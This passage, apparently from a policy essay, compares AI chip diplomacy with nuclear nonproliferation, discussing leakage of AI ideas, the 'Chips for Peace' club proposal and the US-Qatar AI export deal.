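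Hatz replies that even where the two technologies differ, the comparison can provide concepts for describing rivalry, help identify policies that won't work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Wartime secrecy, for example, failed. Ord, another author in the review, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project despite its heavy security, and expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak as well. If so, a patron can't count on its methods staying scarce and should rely more on chips. Hatz's defence is persuasive for the narrower question of offers, because other governments can learn about patrons from the broken promises to Ukraine and Libya, whatever technology is at stake.

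Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in the review, warn that clubs of advanced states can harden the division between states that have a technology and those that don't. Critics have long said the same about the NPT. "Chips for Peace" would share benefits with members but deny inputs to everyone else, so a state outside the club might see the offer mainly as a threat.

The largest difference may be what the patron wants. American governments offered reactors, aid and protection because they wanted fewer nuclear-armed states. The United States now mostly wants foreign governments to buy its AI rather than China's. The Commerce Department presents the Qatari deal as a way to increase American exports and secure America's lead, and the conditions it lists concern security and who the customers are, without limiting what models Qatar may train.
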